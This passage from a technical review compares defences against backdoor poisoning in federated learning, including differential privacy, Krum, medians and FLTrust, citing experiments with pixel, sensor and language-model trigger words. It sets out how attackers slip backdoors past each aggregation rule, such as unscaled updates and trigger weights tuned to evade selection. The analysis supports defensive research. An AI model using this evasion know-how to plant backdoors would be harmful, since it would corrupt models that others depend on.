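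Weak differential privacy uses the same operations as central differential privacy but adds too little noise to provide real privacy. Privacy loss accumulates over rounds. By the simplest accounting, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per round becomes 30 after 300 rounds, which would allow one participant's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

A real deployment would need the server to enforce the limit on update size, because a malicious client could skip a limit applied during its own training. Naseri and colleagues write that the server shortens the updates in their central version, but their pseudocode puts this step inside the client's training.

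### One attacker in every round

Naseri and colleagues tested all these defences against their white-pixel trigger on EMNIST and their red-car semantic trigger on CIFAR-10, with one attacker in each of 300 rounds. Main-task accuracy is in brackets.

| Defence | White pixel | Red cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% (92%) | 90% (84%) |
| Norm bound of 5 for digits, 10 for cars | 37% (about 90%) | 26% (unchanged) |
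| Norm bound of 3 | 7% (about 90%) | Not reported |
| Weak differential privacy, same bounds of 5 and 10 | 16% (about 90%) | 14% (little change) |
| Central, $\varepsilon$ of 3 and 2.8 | 6% (78%) | 8% (78%) |
| Central, $\varepsilon$ of 8 and 6 | 38% (83%) | 48% (82%) |
| Local, $\varepsilon$ of 3 and 2.5 | 10% (62% or 69%) | 10% (67%) |
| Local, $\varepsilon$ of 7.5 and 7 | 47% (82%) | 43% (79%) |

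(The paper gives two different accuracies for local privacy at $\varepsilon = 3$.)

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than norm bounding. For the white pixel, that conclusion depends on using a bound of 5 for the comparison. With a bound of 3, the backdoor succeeded 7% of the time, against 6% with strong central differential privacy, and the model classified about 90% of ordinary digits correctly instead of 78%. With the larger $\varepsilon$ of 8, central privacy was no better than the bound of 5 and still reduced accuracy. Differential privacy gives some protection against backdoors to someone who wants privacy anyway, but a tight bound is probably the better starting point if the only goal is to stop a lone attacker. For red cars, the comparison is incomplete because they report only a bound of 10.

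The low rates also suggest that images of 0, the attacker's label, did not count as successes. A model that is right on 90% of digits recognises most real 0s, so if those had counted, the rate could hardly have fallen to 7%. A model with no backdoor, if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, would call about 1% of the other digits 0 at 90% accuracy and about 2% at 78%. The measured rates are higher, so a little of the backdoor probably survived both defences.

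The jump from 7% to 37% between bounds of 3 and 5 shows that the bound must be chosen carefully, since the attacker's maximum contribution per round rises only from 0.125 to 0.21. The runs stopped after 300 rounds, so it is unclear whether the 7% would have held steady or kept climbing.

Norm bounding was less effective against triggers in text. On Reddit comments, three trigger sentences about London succeeded about 80% of the time without a defence and between 60% and 70% with a bound of 10. Even with central differential privacy, they succeeded between 39% and 50% of the time. As with other rare phrases, honest training would probably undo little of a slow attacker's progress between rounds.

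### When many clients are malicious

A norm bound limits the size of each attacker's update but not the sum of all attackers' updates. With a bound of 5, one attacker among 24 clients can move the shared model by at most 0.21 per round. Fifty attackers among 100 clients can together move it by 2.5, twelve times as far.

When Naseri and colleagues tested 50 attackers with update size bounded at 5 for digits and 10 for CIFAR-10, the white-pixel attack still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 98%, and the red-car attack 68%, down from 85%. The defence also reduced main-task accuracy more than in the one-attacker experiment, from 96% to 91% on digits and from 86% to 78% on CIFAR-10. The digit clients had more data than in that experiment, so honest updates were probably larger, and the same bound of 5 may have shrunk them too. Adding weak noise lowered the attacks' success rates to 42% and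 60% but reduced accuracy further.

Central differential privacy worked better than one might expect from the one-attacker results, though only against fewer attackers. With ten attackers among 100 clients, it reduced the backdoor success rate from 67% to 20% for the white pixel and from 58% to 30% for red cars. Main-task accuracy on digits fell from 98% to 82%.

Half of all clients is an extreme share for a phone service, but three colluding hospitals in a group of six would reach it.

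### Noise that only honest clients add

Under local differential privacy, each client adds its own noise, so a malicious client can leave it out. The central version avoids this weakness. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip the noise, the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence at all, and main-task accuracy with 30 attackers dropped from 96% to 76% on digits and from 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10. When the same number of attackers did add noise on EMNIST, the white-pixel backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 35%.

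Their explanation is that noise and clipping restrict what an honest client can learn in a round, so a client without those restrictions has more influence on the shared model. In the toy model, with one attacker among 24 clients and 10% of honest images sideways, honest corrections hold the probability of the attacker's label at 30%. If privacy protection shrinks those corrections to a quarter of their strength, the probability settles at 63% and the backdoor works. A corner pixel faces no honest corrections that could be weakened, but it has less evidence to overcome when the model has learned the strokes less well.

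Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved a related result for surveys and other statistics. Any locally private method that collects one round of answers is much easier to manipulate than a method without privacy, and manipulation gets easier as privacy gets stronger. In a yes-or-no survey at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, each honest person gives the true answer about 62% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The analyst has to scale up the results to correct for the false answers, so one changed answer shifts the estimate by about four people instead of one. Federated averaging involves many rounds and does no such scaling, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

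Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, report that backdoors can survive differentially private federated training.

### What a certificate guarantees

These success rates come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer on a given input. *CRFL* (2021) introduced the first method for certifying robustness to backdoors in federated learning. The method clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them during training, then smooths them at test time.

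Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derive a certificate directly from central differential privacy. Imagine training the model many times with fresh noise. Let $F_A$ be the average probability of the most likely label for an image and $F_B$ that of the runner-up. Leaving $\delta$ aside, $k$ malicious clients can lower $F_A$ by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and raise $F_B$ by at most the same factor. The top label therefore stays on top if:

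$$e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A > e^{k\varepsilon}F_B, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and probabilities of 97% for the top label and 3% for the runner-up, the limit is 2.8 attackers, so two cannot change the answer whatever they send. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the value Naseri and colleagues used on digits, the top label would have to be more than 400 times as likely as the runner-up to be safe from even one attacker. Their 6% was measured against one attack, and the theory guarantees far less protection.

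More noise lowers $\varepsilon$ but also reduces the model's confidence in its predictions, so a moderate amount gives the best certificate. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues got the best result at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.63, where they could certify some images against about four attackers among 200 clients. Even a completely confident model would not have done much better, because with their $\delta$ the full formula cannot exceed 4.5 attackers at that $\varepsilon$. The task was only to tell 0s from 1s, which the model did with 97% accuracy. When clients' data was non-IID, the model was less confident and the certificate covered fewer attackers.

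The certificate means that a 7 with a backdoor trigger, such as a white corner pixel, gets the same label as it would from a model trained without the attackers. Xie and colleagues computed certified accuracy on clean images, but the theorem holds for any input.

They also prove a limit on how far attackers can lower the model's loss on triggered images, where a lower loss means the model fits the backdoor better. Again leaving $\delta$ aside, $k$ attackers can reduce that loss to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without an attack. Stronger privacy always tightens this limit, but at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ it still allows four attackers to cut the loss to 8% of that value.

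The guarantee holds only if the number of attackers stays below the limit and the server is honest, enforces the bound and adds the noise. The privacy accounting also assumes random sampling, so the same $\varepsilon$ does not cover an attacker who gets into every round. Estimating the averages $F_A$ and $F_B$ is another practical problem. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to do it, and each extra model further reduces the clients' privacy.

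If the clients add the noise themselves, the certificate covers a number of poisoned images instead of a number of malicious clients, about 12 images on MNIST. It holds only if the attackers follow the private training procedure, so it does not cover the attackers who benefited most in the experiments of Naseri and colleagues.

### Certifying the trigger as well

An honestly trained model can also misclassify a triggered image, as when an added plus sign makes a 1 look like a 7. In that case, a certificate that compares two models on the same triggered image only guarantees that both give the same wrong label. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the stronger guarantee that the label predicted for a clean image stays the same even if an attacker adds or removes up to $R$ training examples and also changes the test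 image by a limited distance.

The method randomises both training and testing, for example by adding noise to the test image, and combines the two privacy guarantees into one. One version splits the training data into 100 parts and fits a separate model to each, so ten changed examples can affect at most ten models.

The permitted change to the test image is measured as a Euclidean distance in pixel values, and one of the paper's MNIST experiments allows a distance of 0.2. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, so even the smallest trigger in the federated experiments is five times that limit. A sideways digit exceeds the limit by much more, since fully changing 100 pixels gives a distance of 10.

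The experiments also used ordinary training on a single dataset. In federated learning, one malicious client can contribute hundreds of poisoned images, which quickly reaches the limit $R$. This certificate also does not cover model replacement, because the attacker edits the update directly instead of adding or removing training examples.

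## Do Krum, medians, trimmed means and sign votes keep the backdoor out?

A norm bound shrinks a malicious update, but the update still enters the average. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a calculation that a few unusual updates cannot move far. They have had mixed results against backdoors. In one study, Krum, which keeps one client's update and discards the rest, cut attack success from 95% to 6%. In another, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time under a median. None of these rules works with ordinary secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

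### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum for distributed training in which some clients are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything, through malice or malfunction. They first proved that one such client can determine the result of any weighted average, by the same reasoning as model replacement.

Two colluding attackers can defeat the obvious alternative, which is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose three honest clients send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100, and the other sends 25.8, which is about the mean of all five numbers. Total squared distance is smallest at the mean, so the server picks 25.8.

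Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, the server does the following:

1. For each update $u_k$, it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, a set called $N_k$.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours to get a score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. In a tie, the client with the lower number wins.

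$$s_k = \sum_{j\in N_k}\lVert u_k-u_j\rVert^2$$

Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires $n > 2f+2$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers, so at least five clients are needed to withstand one attacker. If five clients each send a single number and the last client is malicious, Krum computes each number's score from its two nearest neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest others | Score |
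|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 29.65 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and the server takes 1.0. Plain averaging would have given 1.84.

If the attacker sends 1.05 instead of 5, its update scores 0.005, the lowest of the five, and the server selects it. This is harmless when the update is a single number, but a real update has many entries, and the others can carry the backdoor. Suppose each update has a second entry for the trigger pixel's weight, which honest clients leave at 0 and the attacker sets to 0.08. The malicious update now scores 0.0178 and the best honest ones 0.0189, so the server still selects the malicious one. In this example, the attacker can raise the second entry to about 0.087 before the server selects an honest update instead.

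That limit depends on how much the honest clients differ. If their first entries were ten times as far apart, the attacker could put ten times as much into the trigger weight. In a real network, honest updates can differ in a million or more entries, so changing the few entries that a trigger depends on may add little to the total distance.

Krum also doesn't dilute the update it selects. When it picks the malicious update, the shared model moves by all of that update instead of a fifth of it. In the toy model of the corner pixel with 24 clients, plain averaging needed about 40 rounds to make a triggered 7 read as a 0, but two rounds in which the server selected the attacker would raise the probability of that misreading to 71%. A server that picked one of the 24 clients at random would, on average, let in as much of the attacker's update as FedAvg does, so Krum helps only if it picks attackers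 less often than random selection would.

Discarding all but one update also wastes most of the honest clients' work. Blanchard and colleagues suggested repeating the selection $m$ times, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the $m$ selected updates. Multi-Krum, the version now in common use, scores the updates once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$, it recovers the honest mean of 1.05 in the first example.

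### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter in turn, lines up the clients' values for it and keeps the middle one. With an even number of clients, it averages the middle two. The trimmed mean instead drops a fixed share $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages what is left:

$$\text{trimmed mean}_i = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{k\in S_i}u_{k,i},\qquad b=\lfloor \beta n\rfloor$$

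Here $u_{k,i}$ is client $k$'s value for parameter $i$, and $S_i$ is the set of clients whose values remain after trimming. This set can differ between parameters, so the server may keep part of a malicious update even if it drops the rest.

### The geometric median

RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, uses the geometric median, the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The distances are not squared. With equally weighted clients, the solution satisfies:

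$$z=\frac{\sum_k u_k/d_k}{\sum_k 1/d_k},\qquad d_k=\lVert u_k-z\rVert$$

The geometric median is a weighted mean in which each update's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the median. If an attacker multiplies an update by 24, it ends up roughly 24 times as far away and gets about a 24th of the weight, so scaling gains the attacker almost nothing. But an unscaled malicious update that is about as far from the median as the honest ones keeps the weight it would have in a plain average, so the geometric median does little to stop it.

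### Sign votes and the robust learning rate

In a sign vote, the server adds up the signs of the clients' changes to each parameter, ignoring their size, and takes a step of fixed size in the majority's direction. This prevents one client from dominating with a huge update, but it makes the problem worse for an unused pixel. The 23 honest clients don't change the corner weight, so their sign is 0, and the attacker wins the vote 1 to 0.

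Ozdayi and colleagues added a minimum margin, $\theta$. If the signs for a parameter add up to less than $\theta$ in either direction, the server reverses its step:

$$\eta_i=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if }\big|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(u_{k,i})\big|\ge\theta\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The server then multiplies the ordinary weighted mean for that parameter by $\eta_i$, the robust learning rate. For the corner pixel, the margin is only 1, so the server lowers the weight by as much as averaging would have raised it. After 50 rounds the weight is close to −5, and a white corner has become strong evidence against the attacker's label. No ordinary digit has a white corner, so this doesn't change how the model classifies ordinary digits. But on parameters where honest clients disagree, reversing the step undoes useful learning.

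In their non-IID experiment, about 33 clients took part per round, three of them malicious on average, and $\theta$ was 7. To reach that margin, at least 20 of the 33 clients must vote the same way. If the honest signs for some parameter were coin tosses, three attackers voting together would reach it in their favour about 29% of the time. The rule therefore makes a backdoor harder to learn but doesn't block every part of it.

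The table applies each rule to the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.84 |
| Krum | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging four | 1.05 |
| Median | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 |
| Sign vote | One fixed step upwards |
| Robust learning rate, $\theta = 3$ | 1.84, because all five agree on the direction |

The last row shows that the robust learning rate does not limit the size of updates, so a server that uses it also needs a norm bound against scaled updates.

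### Guarantees about convergence

These rules come mostly from work on problems other than backdoors. Ozdayi and colleagues point out that median-type rules are mainly meant to stop untargeted attacks, and a rule can protect the main task without keeping a backdoor out.

The proof for Krum guarantees only that the selected update points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the direction that most quickly reduces the model's error. A client that trains on a mixture of clean and triggered digits can easily send an update that meets this condition, because most of its training improves the model on ordinary digits.

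The proof also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that their updates are fairly consistent. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\delta$ the typical distance of an honest client's estimate from it. The guarantee requires:

$$\lVert g\rVert > c(n,f)\,\delta,\qquad c(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

With 24 clients and one attacker, $c$ is about 7.1, so honest estimates must typically differ from the true gradient by less than a seventh of its length. Near convergence, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the differences between clients remain, so the condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues say that malicious clients can then exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. Krum's guarantee is therefore weakest late in training, when honest updates cancel out and an attacker might want to inject a backdoor.

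Later theory covers non-IID clients, at a price. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant of Krum that counts one more neighbour. Let $H$ be the honest clients and $\bar u_H$ the mean of their updates. The selected update $u^*$ then satisfies:

$$\lVert u^*-\bar u_H\rVert^2\le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\lVert u_k-\bar u_H\rVert^2,\qquad \kappa=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

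For one attacker among 24 clients, $\kappa$ is about 6.3, so the result can be up to 2.5 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is. This allowed distance grows as the clients' data differ more. The bound also limits only distance, and a backdoored update can be close to the honest mean.

When data is uneven across clients, robust rules also discard updates from honest minorities along with those from attackers. Suppose only eight of 24 clients hold any 9s, and each adds 0.3 to a weight that helps recognise 9s. The mean update is 0.1, but the median is 0 because the other 16 clients leave the weight unchanged.

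The honest clients who could correct a sideways-digit backdoor may be in the minority, and Krum might never select them. A median gives them more influence because it counts clients instead of images. One honest client with a few correctly labelled sideways digits can offset one attacker with hundreds of mislabelled ones if both change the same weight.

### Why the median works exactly in the toy model

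In the toy model of the corner pixel, the median keeps the trigger weight at exactly 0 because 23 of the 24 clients never change it. The weight stays at 0 with up to 11 attackers. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end also keeps it at 0 against a single attacker, but with two attackers, one attacker's value remains in the average.

The exact result depends on all the honest values being identical. In a convolutional network, training on ordinary digits also changes most of the weights that hold a backdoor, so the honest values are spread out. Suppose the 23 honest values for one weight lie 0.01 apart, from −0.11 to 0.11, and the attacker's value is above them all. The middle two of the 24 values are 0 and 0.01, so the median is 0.005. It would be 0 without the attacker, so the attacker still raises the median slightly, by the same amount however large the attacker's value is.

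If that happens in every round and nothing pushes the weight back, the weight rises by 0.005 per round. It passes 3, the point at which the triggered 7 becomes a 0, after about 600 rounds, compared with 40 under the mean. The median therefore slows the attack but doesn't stop it. If the honest values are ten times as far apart, the weight rises by 0.05 per round and the attack takes only about 60 rounds. Non-IID data can therefore remove most of the median's advantage over the mean.

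### The plus-sign experiments

Ozdayi and colleagues ran the most direct test of these rules against pixel-pattern triggers. One client in ten was malicious and used the plus-sign trigger. The table shows main-task accuracy in brackets.

| Rule | Sandals as sneakers, Fashion-MNIST, IID | 1s as 7s, EMNIST, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% (93.4%) | 99.3% (98.5%) |
| Median | 100% (92.8%) | 82.3% (96.3%) |
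| Sign vote | 100% (92.9%) | 99.8% (97.6%) |
| Robust learning rate | 0% (92.9%) | 0% (95.2%) |

The median made no difference to the backdoor on clothing images and only a modest difference on digits. Adding a norm bound and a little noise to the median did not help on digits, where the backdoor then succeeded 95.2% of the time.

A likely reason is that the attackers never scaled their updates, so outlier-based rules had much less to detect. Unlike plain relabelling, a pattern trigger does not require scaling. Norm bounds failed in the same experiment, probably for the same reason. Honest updates on Fashion-MNIST had a norm of about 6, and even a bound of 2 left the backdoor's success rate at 100%.

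The median did much better against some other patterns. On non-IID digits with a copyright logo in the bottom right, the median with a norm bound of 1 reduced attack success to 0.1% and kept main-task accuracy at 96.5%. With the plus sign, the lowest reported attack success for the median was 10.5%, and that also required the robust learning rate. The plus sign can make a 1 resemble a 7, so ordinary training may already push the model towards the attacker's label. On Fashion-MNIST, the median needed heavy noise to reduce attack success to 2–11% for any of the four patterns, and main-task accuracy fell to 86–89%. These results use the best settings for each pattern, which a server could not identify without knowing the trigger.

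The robust learning rate looks far stronger, keeping backdoor success near zero across many combinations of pattern, norm bound and noise. However, one entry for the copyright logo is 98.7% in a column of zeros, which may be a misprint or a failed run, and one noisy setting for the plus sign on digits gives 28.4%. The appendix results for the square on non-IID digits repeat those for clothing, apparently through a copying error. On CIFAR-10, where the attackers wanted dogs with a plus sign labelled as horses, the rule cut success from 88.6% to 9.0%, compared with 6.6% for a model trained without an attack.

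The rule slows training and reduces main-task accuracy, and the accuracy loss grows with the number of attackers the server is set to withstand. On Fashion-MNIST with 40% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 0%, but main-task accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.5%.

To save time, Ozdayi and colleagues also tried training normally and switching the rule on near convergence. On clothing, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within 83 rounds. On digits, with $\theta$ at 7, it fell from 99% to 2%, then rose to 45% by round 500. Raising $\theta$ to 8 kept it at 1.4%, with main-task accuracy of 93.4%. Whether the defence worked therefore depended on a single vote, and an operator who doesn't know how many attackers there are has no sure way to choose the margin.

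### Four aircraft operators

The best result for Krum comes from *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, August 2026). The study simulated four operators that each held sensor records from 50 jet engines. The shared model used readings from 17 sensors over 30 flight cycles to predict, among other things, whether an engine was within 30 cycles of failure.

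Their trigger resembles a single-pixel trigger. In 30% of its records, the attacker changed one of the 510 numbers, setting a temperature reading in the last cycle far below normal, and relabelled the engine as healthy. It then trained normally, without scaling its update. Attack success was the share of failing engines that the model classified as healthy when the trigger was present. The table gives averages over five runs. In the harder data, engines operated under six sets of conditions instead of one.

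| Setting | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Six clients | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Four clients, harder data | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

With four clients, the trimmed mean and the median give the same result because both average the middle two values. If the attacker's value is one of those two, it has a weight of one half, compared with one quarter in a plain mean. The rules therefore help only to the extent that malicious values lie at the extremes.

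With four clients, Krum scores each update against only its nearest neighbour, so the server always keeps one of the two updates that are closest to each other. Two honest operators had engines with a single type of fault, while the attacker and the remaining operator had engines with two. If the first two operators usually sent the most similar updates, Krum would have picked an honest one for reasons that have little to do with detecting a backdoor. Mitra and colleagues do not test this, but they acknowledge that four clients is one too few for Krum's guarantee. The result with six clients, which meets the guarantee's minimum, is better evidence, although the undefended attack was also much weaker there.

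Attack success varied widely between the averaged runs. With four clients, Krum reduced it to exactly 0% in two of the five runs, and the standard deviation was 10 points. Mitra and colleagues measured success at the round with the best score on clean test data, which was not necessarily the last round. This choice can greatly affect the result. In a related experiment in which each client kept part of the model private, success against honest clients was 14% in a run whose best round was the 11th and 100% in one whose best round was the 45th.

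Krum made the model less accurate even when nobody attacked. The typical error in predicting an engine's remaining life was 18.7 cycles with Krum, against 16.6 with FedAvg. The four operators averaged 17.9 when each trained alone, so they gained nothing by cooperating under Krum. The study's test with two attackers used an untargeted attack, so it does not show whether Krum would stop two operators who plant the same backdoor.

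### A 3×3 patch that nothing removed

A June 2026 test had very different results. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) had malicious clients add a 3 × 3 pixel patch to their images and relabel them. Averaged over rounds 31 to 80, the backdoor succeeded 23.4% of the time with FedAvg, 20.3% with the trimmed mean and 22.6% with RFA. Their defence, which also uses each client's training loss, reduced this to 9.4%.

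RFA's small effect is what the inverse-distance formula predicts for unscaled updates, though Che and colleagues do not say whether the attackers scaled theirs. The experiment is weak evidence about the rules in general because neither the attack nor the model worked well. Main-task accuracy was between 43% and 48%, apparently on CIFAR-10, where the study's other models reached about 60%. A ten-class model that is right 45% of the time and spreads its errors evenly gives any particular wrong label to about 6% of images. A defence could therefore remove only about 17 points of the undefended backdoor's 23% success rate, and differences of one to three points could easily be chance.

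That comparison does not include Krum. Che and colleagues tested Multi-Krum only on relabelled images without a trigger, with two of ten clients labelling dogs as cats. Multi-Krum reduced the attack's success rate from 47.1% to 42.0%, and the median reduced it to 34.8%. The abstract's claim that their method cuts backdoor success by more than half relative to Krum seems to rest on these relabelling results.

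They attribute the collapse of Multi-Krum's protection after about 20 rounds to convergence. As the model nears its final state, all updates become short and similar, so malicious ones no longer stand out. This explanation matches the weak point in Krum's proof, but it is hard to test with relabelled dogs, because a model that is right only 60% of the time confuses many dogs with cats even without an attack.

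### Poisoned data among honest clients

Krum did much better in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, a February 2026 study of language models. No client was malicious, but some had unknowingly downloaded training examples with a trigger word such as "Firstly". Ten clients held IID data, and a tenth of each affected client's examples contained the trigger.

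Without a defence, attack success rose from under 1% with one affected client to more than 60% with four. Krum kept it near zero while fewer than half the clients were affected, but lowered main-task accuracy by one or two points. The backdoor succeeded once affected clients were the majority. Their updates resembled one another, so Krum, which selects the update with the lowest score, was likely to choose one of theirs.

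A rival defence that adds artificial updates and then applies a rule such as the median failed even with a clean majority. Attack success rose gradually, much as with no defence. In this study, choosing one whole update worked, but combining parts of many did not.

### Why do the results disagree?

The attackers' share of each round does not explain the pattern. The median failed completely in the plus-sign experiment on clothing images when a tenth of clients were malicious, but it cut the aircraft backdoor's success rate from 45.8% to 11.6% when a sixth were malicious.

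The length of the experiments may explain part of it. The digit runs of Ozdayi and colleagues lasted 500 rounds, and the aircraft runs lasted only 50. If a median slows a backdoor without stopping it, as in the toy model, the median will look much more effective in a short experiment than in a long one.

Krum's success probably depends most on how similar the honest clients are. In the language-model study, all clean clients had the same kind of data, so their updates were close together and an affected client's update stood out. The aircraft operators came in two matching pairs, and with so few clients, one matching honest pair was enough for Krum to keep the backdoor out. A phone service would have thousands of users who all differ from one another, and neither experiment shows how Krum would choose among them.

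The rules also differ in how much of a malicious update they let through. Krum either accepts the whole update or excludes it, so backdoor accuracy can fall to almost 0% when Krum consistently picks honest clients. A median or trimmed mean lets a little of the update into many parameters. The robust learning rate is harsher than either because it reverses the update to any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction, which may be why it could remove a backdoor that was already in the model.

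None of these four studies tested Krum on a pixel trigger, and none included attackers who adapted to the aggregation rule. Adaptive attackers can often get past Krum, medians and trimmed means. The nearest evidence for a single white pixel is the plus-sign experiment, in which the median usually failed and the robust learning rate usually worked. The sensor-trigger results suggest that Krum might also stop a single-pixel backdoor in a small group of similar clients, but with a noticeable loss of accuracy.

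## Can the server pick out poisoned clients, or repair the model afterwards?

The server can try to identify the malicious clients, or repair the model after training, instead of changing how it combines updates. Results for the first approach conflict. FLAME, a defence that groups clients by the direction of their updates, cut a patch backdoor's success rate from 87% to 28% in one study. In another, the backdoor succeeded more often with FLAME (84%) than with no defence (58%). Repair removed most single-pixel backdoors in the one study here that tested it on them, with some loss of accuracy.

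### Three ways to single out clients

FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust all compare the directions of updates using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Scaling an update doesn't change this value. Like Krum and the median, these defences need a server that can read individual updates.

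FoolsGold assumes that an attacker controls several clients with the same goal, whose updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server takes these steps:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. For each client, it finds the highest similarity between that total and any other client's.
3. It gives the client a weight of roughly one minus that similarity.
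4. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, pushes them towards 0 or 1, and averages the updates with them.

Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.95, and no honest client's similarity to anyone exceeds 0.2. The attackers each get a weight of 0.05, and the honest clients each get at least 0.8. But the weighting can favor a lone attacker if the honest clients have similar data and therefore resemble one another. If 23 honest clients each have a highest similarity of 0.9 and the attacker's is 0.6, each honest client gets a weight of 0.1 and the attacker gets 0.4. This raises the attacker's share of the average from 4% to 15%, before the last step widens the gap further.

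FLAME assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions, while malicious ones point elsewhere. The server first clusters the updates by the angles between them and keeps only the majority group. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median, averages what is left and adds random noise. The shortening and noise are meant to weaken malicious updates that get through the clustering.

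FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on this data to produce its own update, $u_0$. It gives each client a trust score $r_k$, rescales the client's update to the length of $u_0$, and takes a weighted average:

$$r_k=\max\big(0,\cos(u_k,u_0)\big),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\frac{\sum_k r_k\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\,u_k}{\sum_k r_k}$$

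This assumes that the root dataset resembles the clients' data and that a backdoored update points away from $u_0$. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose an update has three entries: one for learning that all clients share, one for adjustment to unusual handwriting, and one for the weight on a trigger pixel. The server's own update is (1, 0, 0). An honest client with unusual handwriting sends (1, 0.75, 0), and an attacker sends (1, 0, 0.3). The honest client's trust score is 0.80, and the attacker's is 0.96. FLTrust then raises the trigger weight by 0.157, slightly more than the 0.15 from a plain average of the two updates. However, FLTrust does prevent the attacker from gaining influence by scaling up the update. If the attacker multiplies it by 10, the plain average raises the trigger weight by 1.5, while FLTrust still raises it by 0.157.

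### Errors in published attack code

*BackFed* put 14 attacks and 17 defences into one framework because published experiments differed too much to compare. Some experiments used one scaled update, others used attacks lasting many rounds, and some gave all the malicious clients the same dataset. The researchers also found errors in the original code.

The most common one concerns when the attacker adds the trigger. Image software usually normalises brightness by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Most attacks added the trigger after this step, but a real attacker can only change the image before it. With the usual MNIST average of 0.13 and standard deviation of 0.31, white becomes 2.8 after normalisation, so a trigger value of 1 is a mid-grey and a value of 5 is brighter than any real image could be.

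The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises the trigger's pixel values, allowed values from −2 to 2, although *BackFed* gives the valid range as 0 to 1. Correcting this made the attack much weaker. Another attack's code miscalculated a distance in the defence it was testing, so the defence missed malicious updates. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

### The defences side by side

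In the main experiments, attackers controlled 10% of clients. Each round, the server randomly sampled 10 of 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 writers on FEMNIST, a version of EMNIST with 62 classes of digits and letters. Each malicious client had its own data and added a fixed patch to 20 of every 64 training images. The patch was 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 4 × 4 on FEMNIST. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. Honest clients then trained the model for another 300.

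The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The number in brackets is how many rounds the backdoor then stayed above 50%. The next column covers a separate test with scaled updates in a single round. The last column shows main-task accuracy for models trained from scratch under each rule with no attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, repeated attack | FEMNIST, repeated attack | CIFAR-10, scaled attack in one round | FEMNIST accuracy, no attack |
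|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% (263) | 65.2% (48) | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm bound | 48.9% (127) | 66.9% (51) | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% (6) | 26.4% (0) | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% (20) | 85.6% (49) | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% (70) | 99.4% (156) | 23.3% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% (0) | 0.2% (0) | 75.8% | 68.2% |
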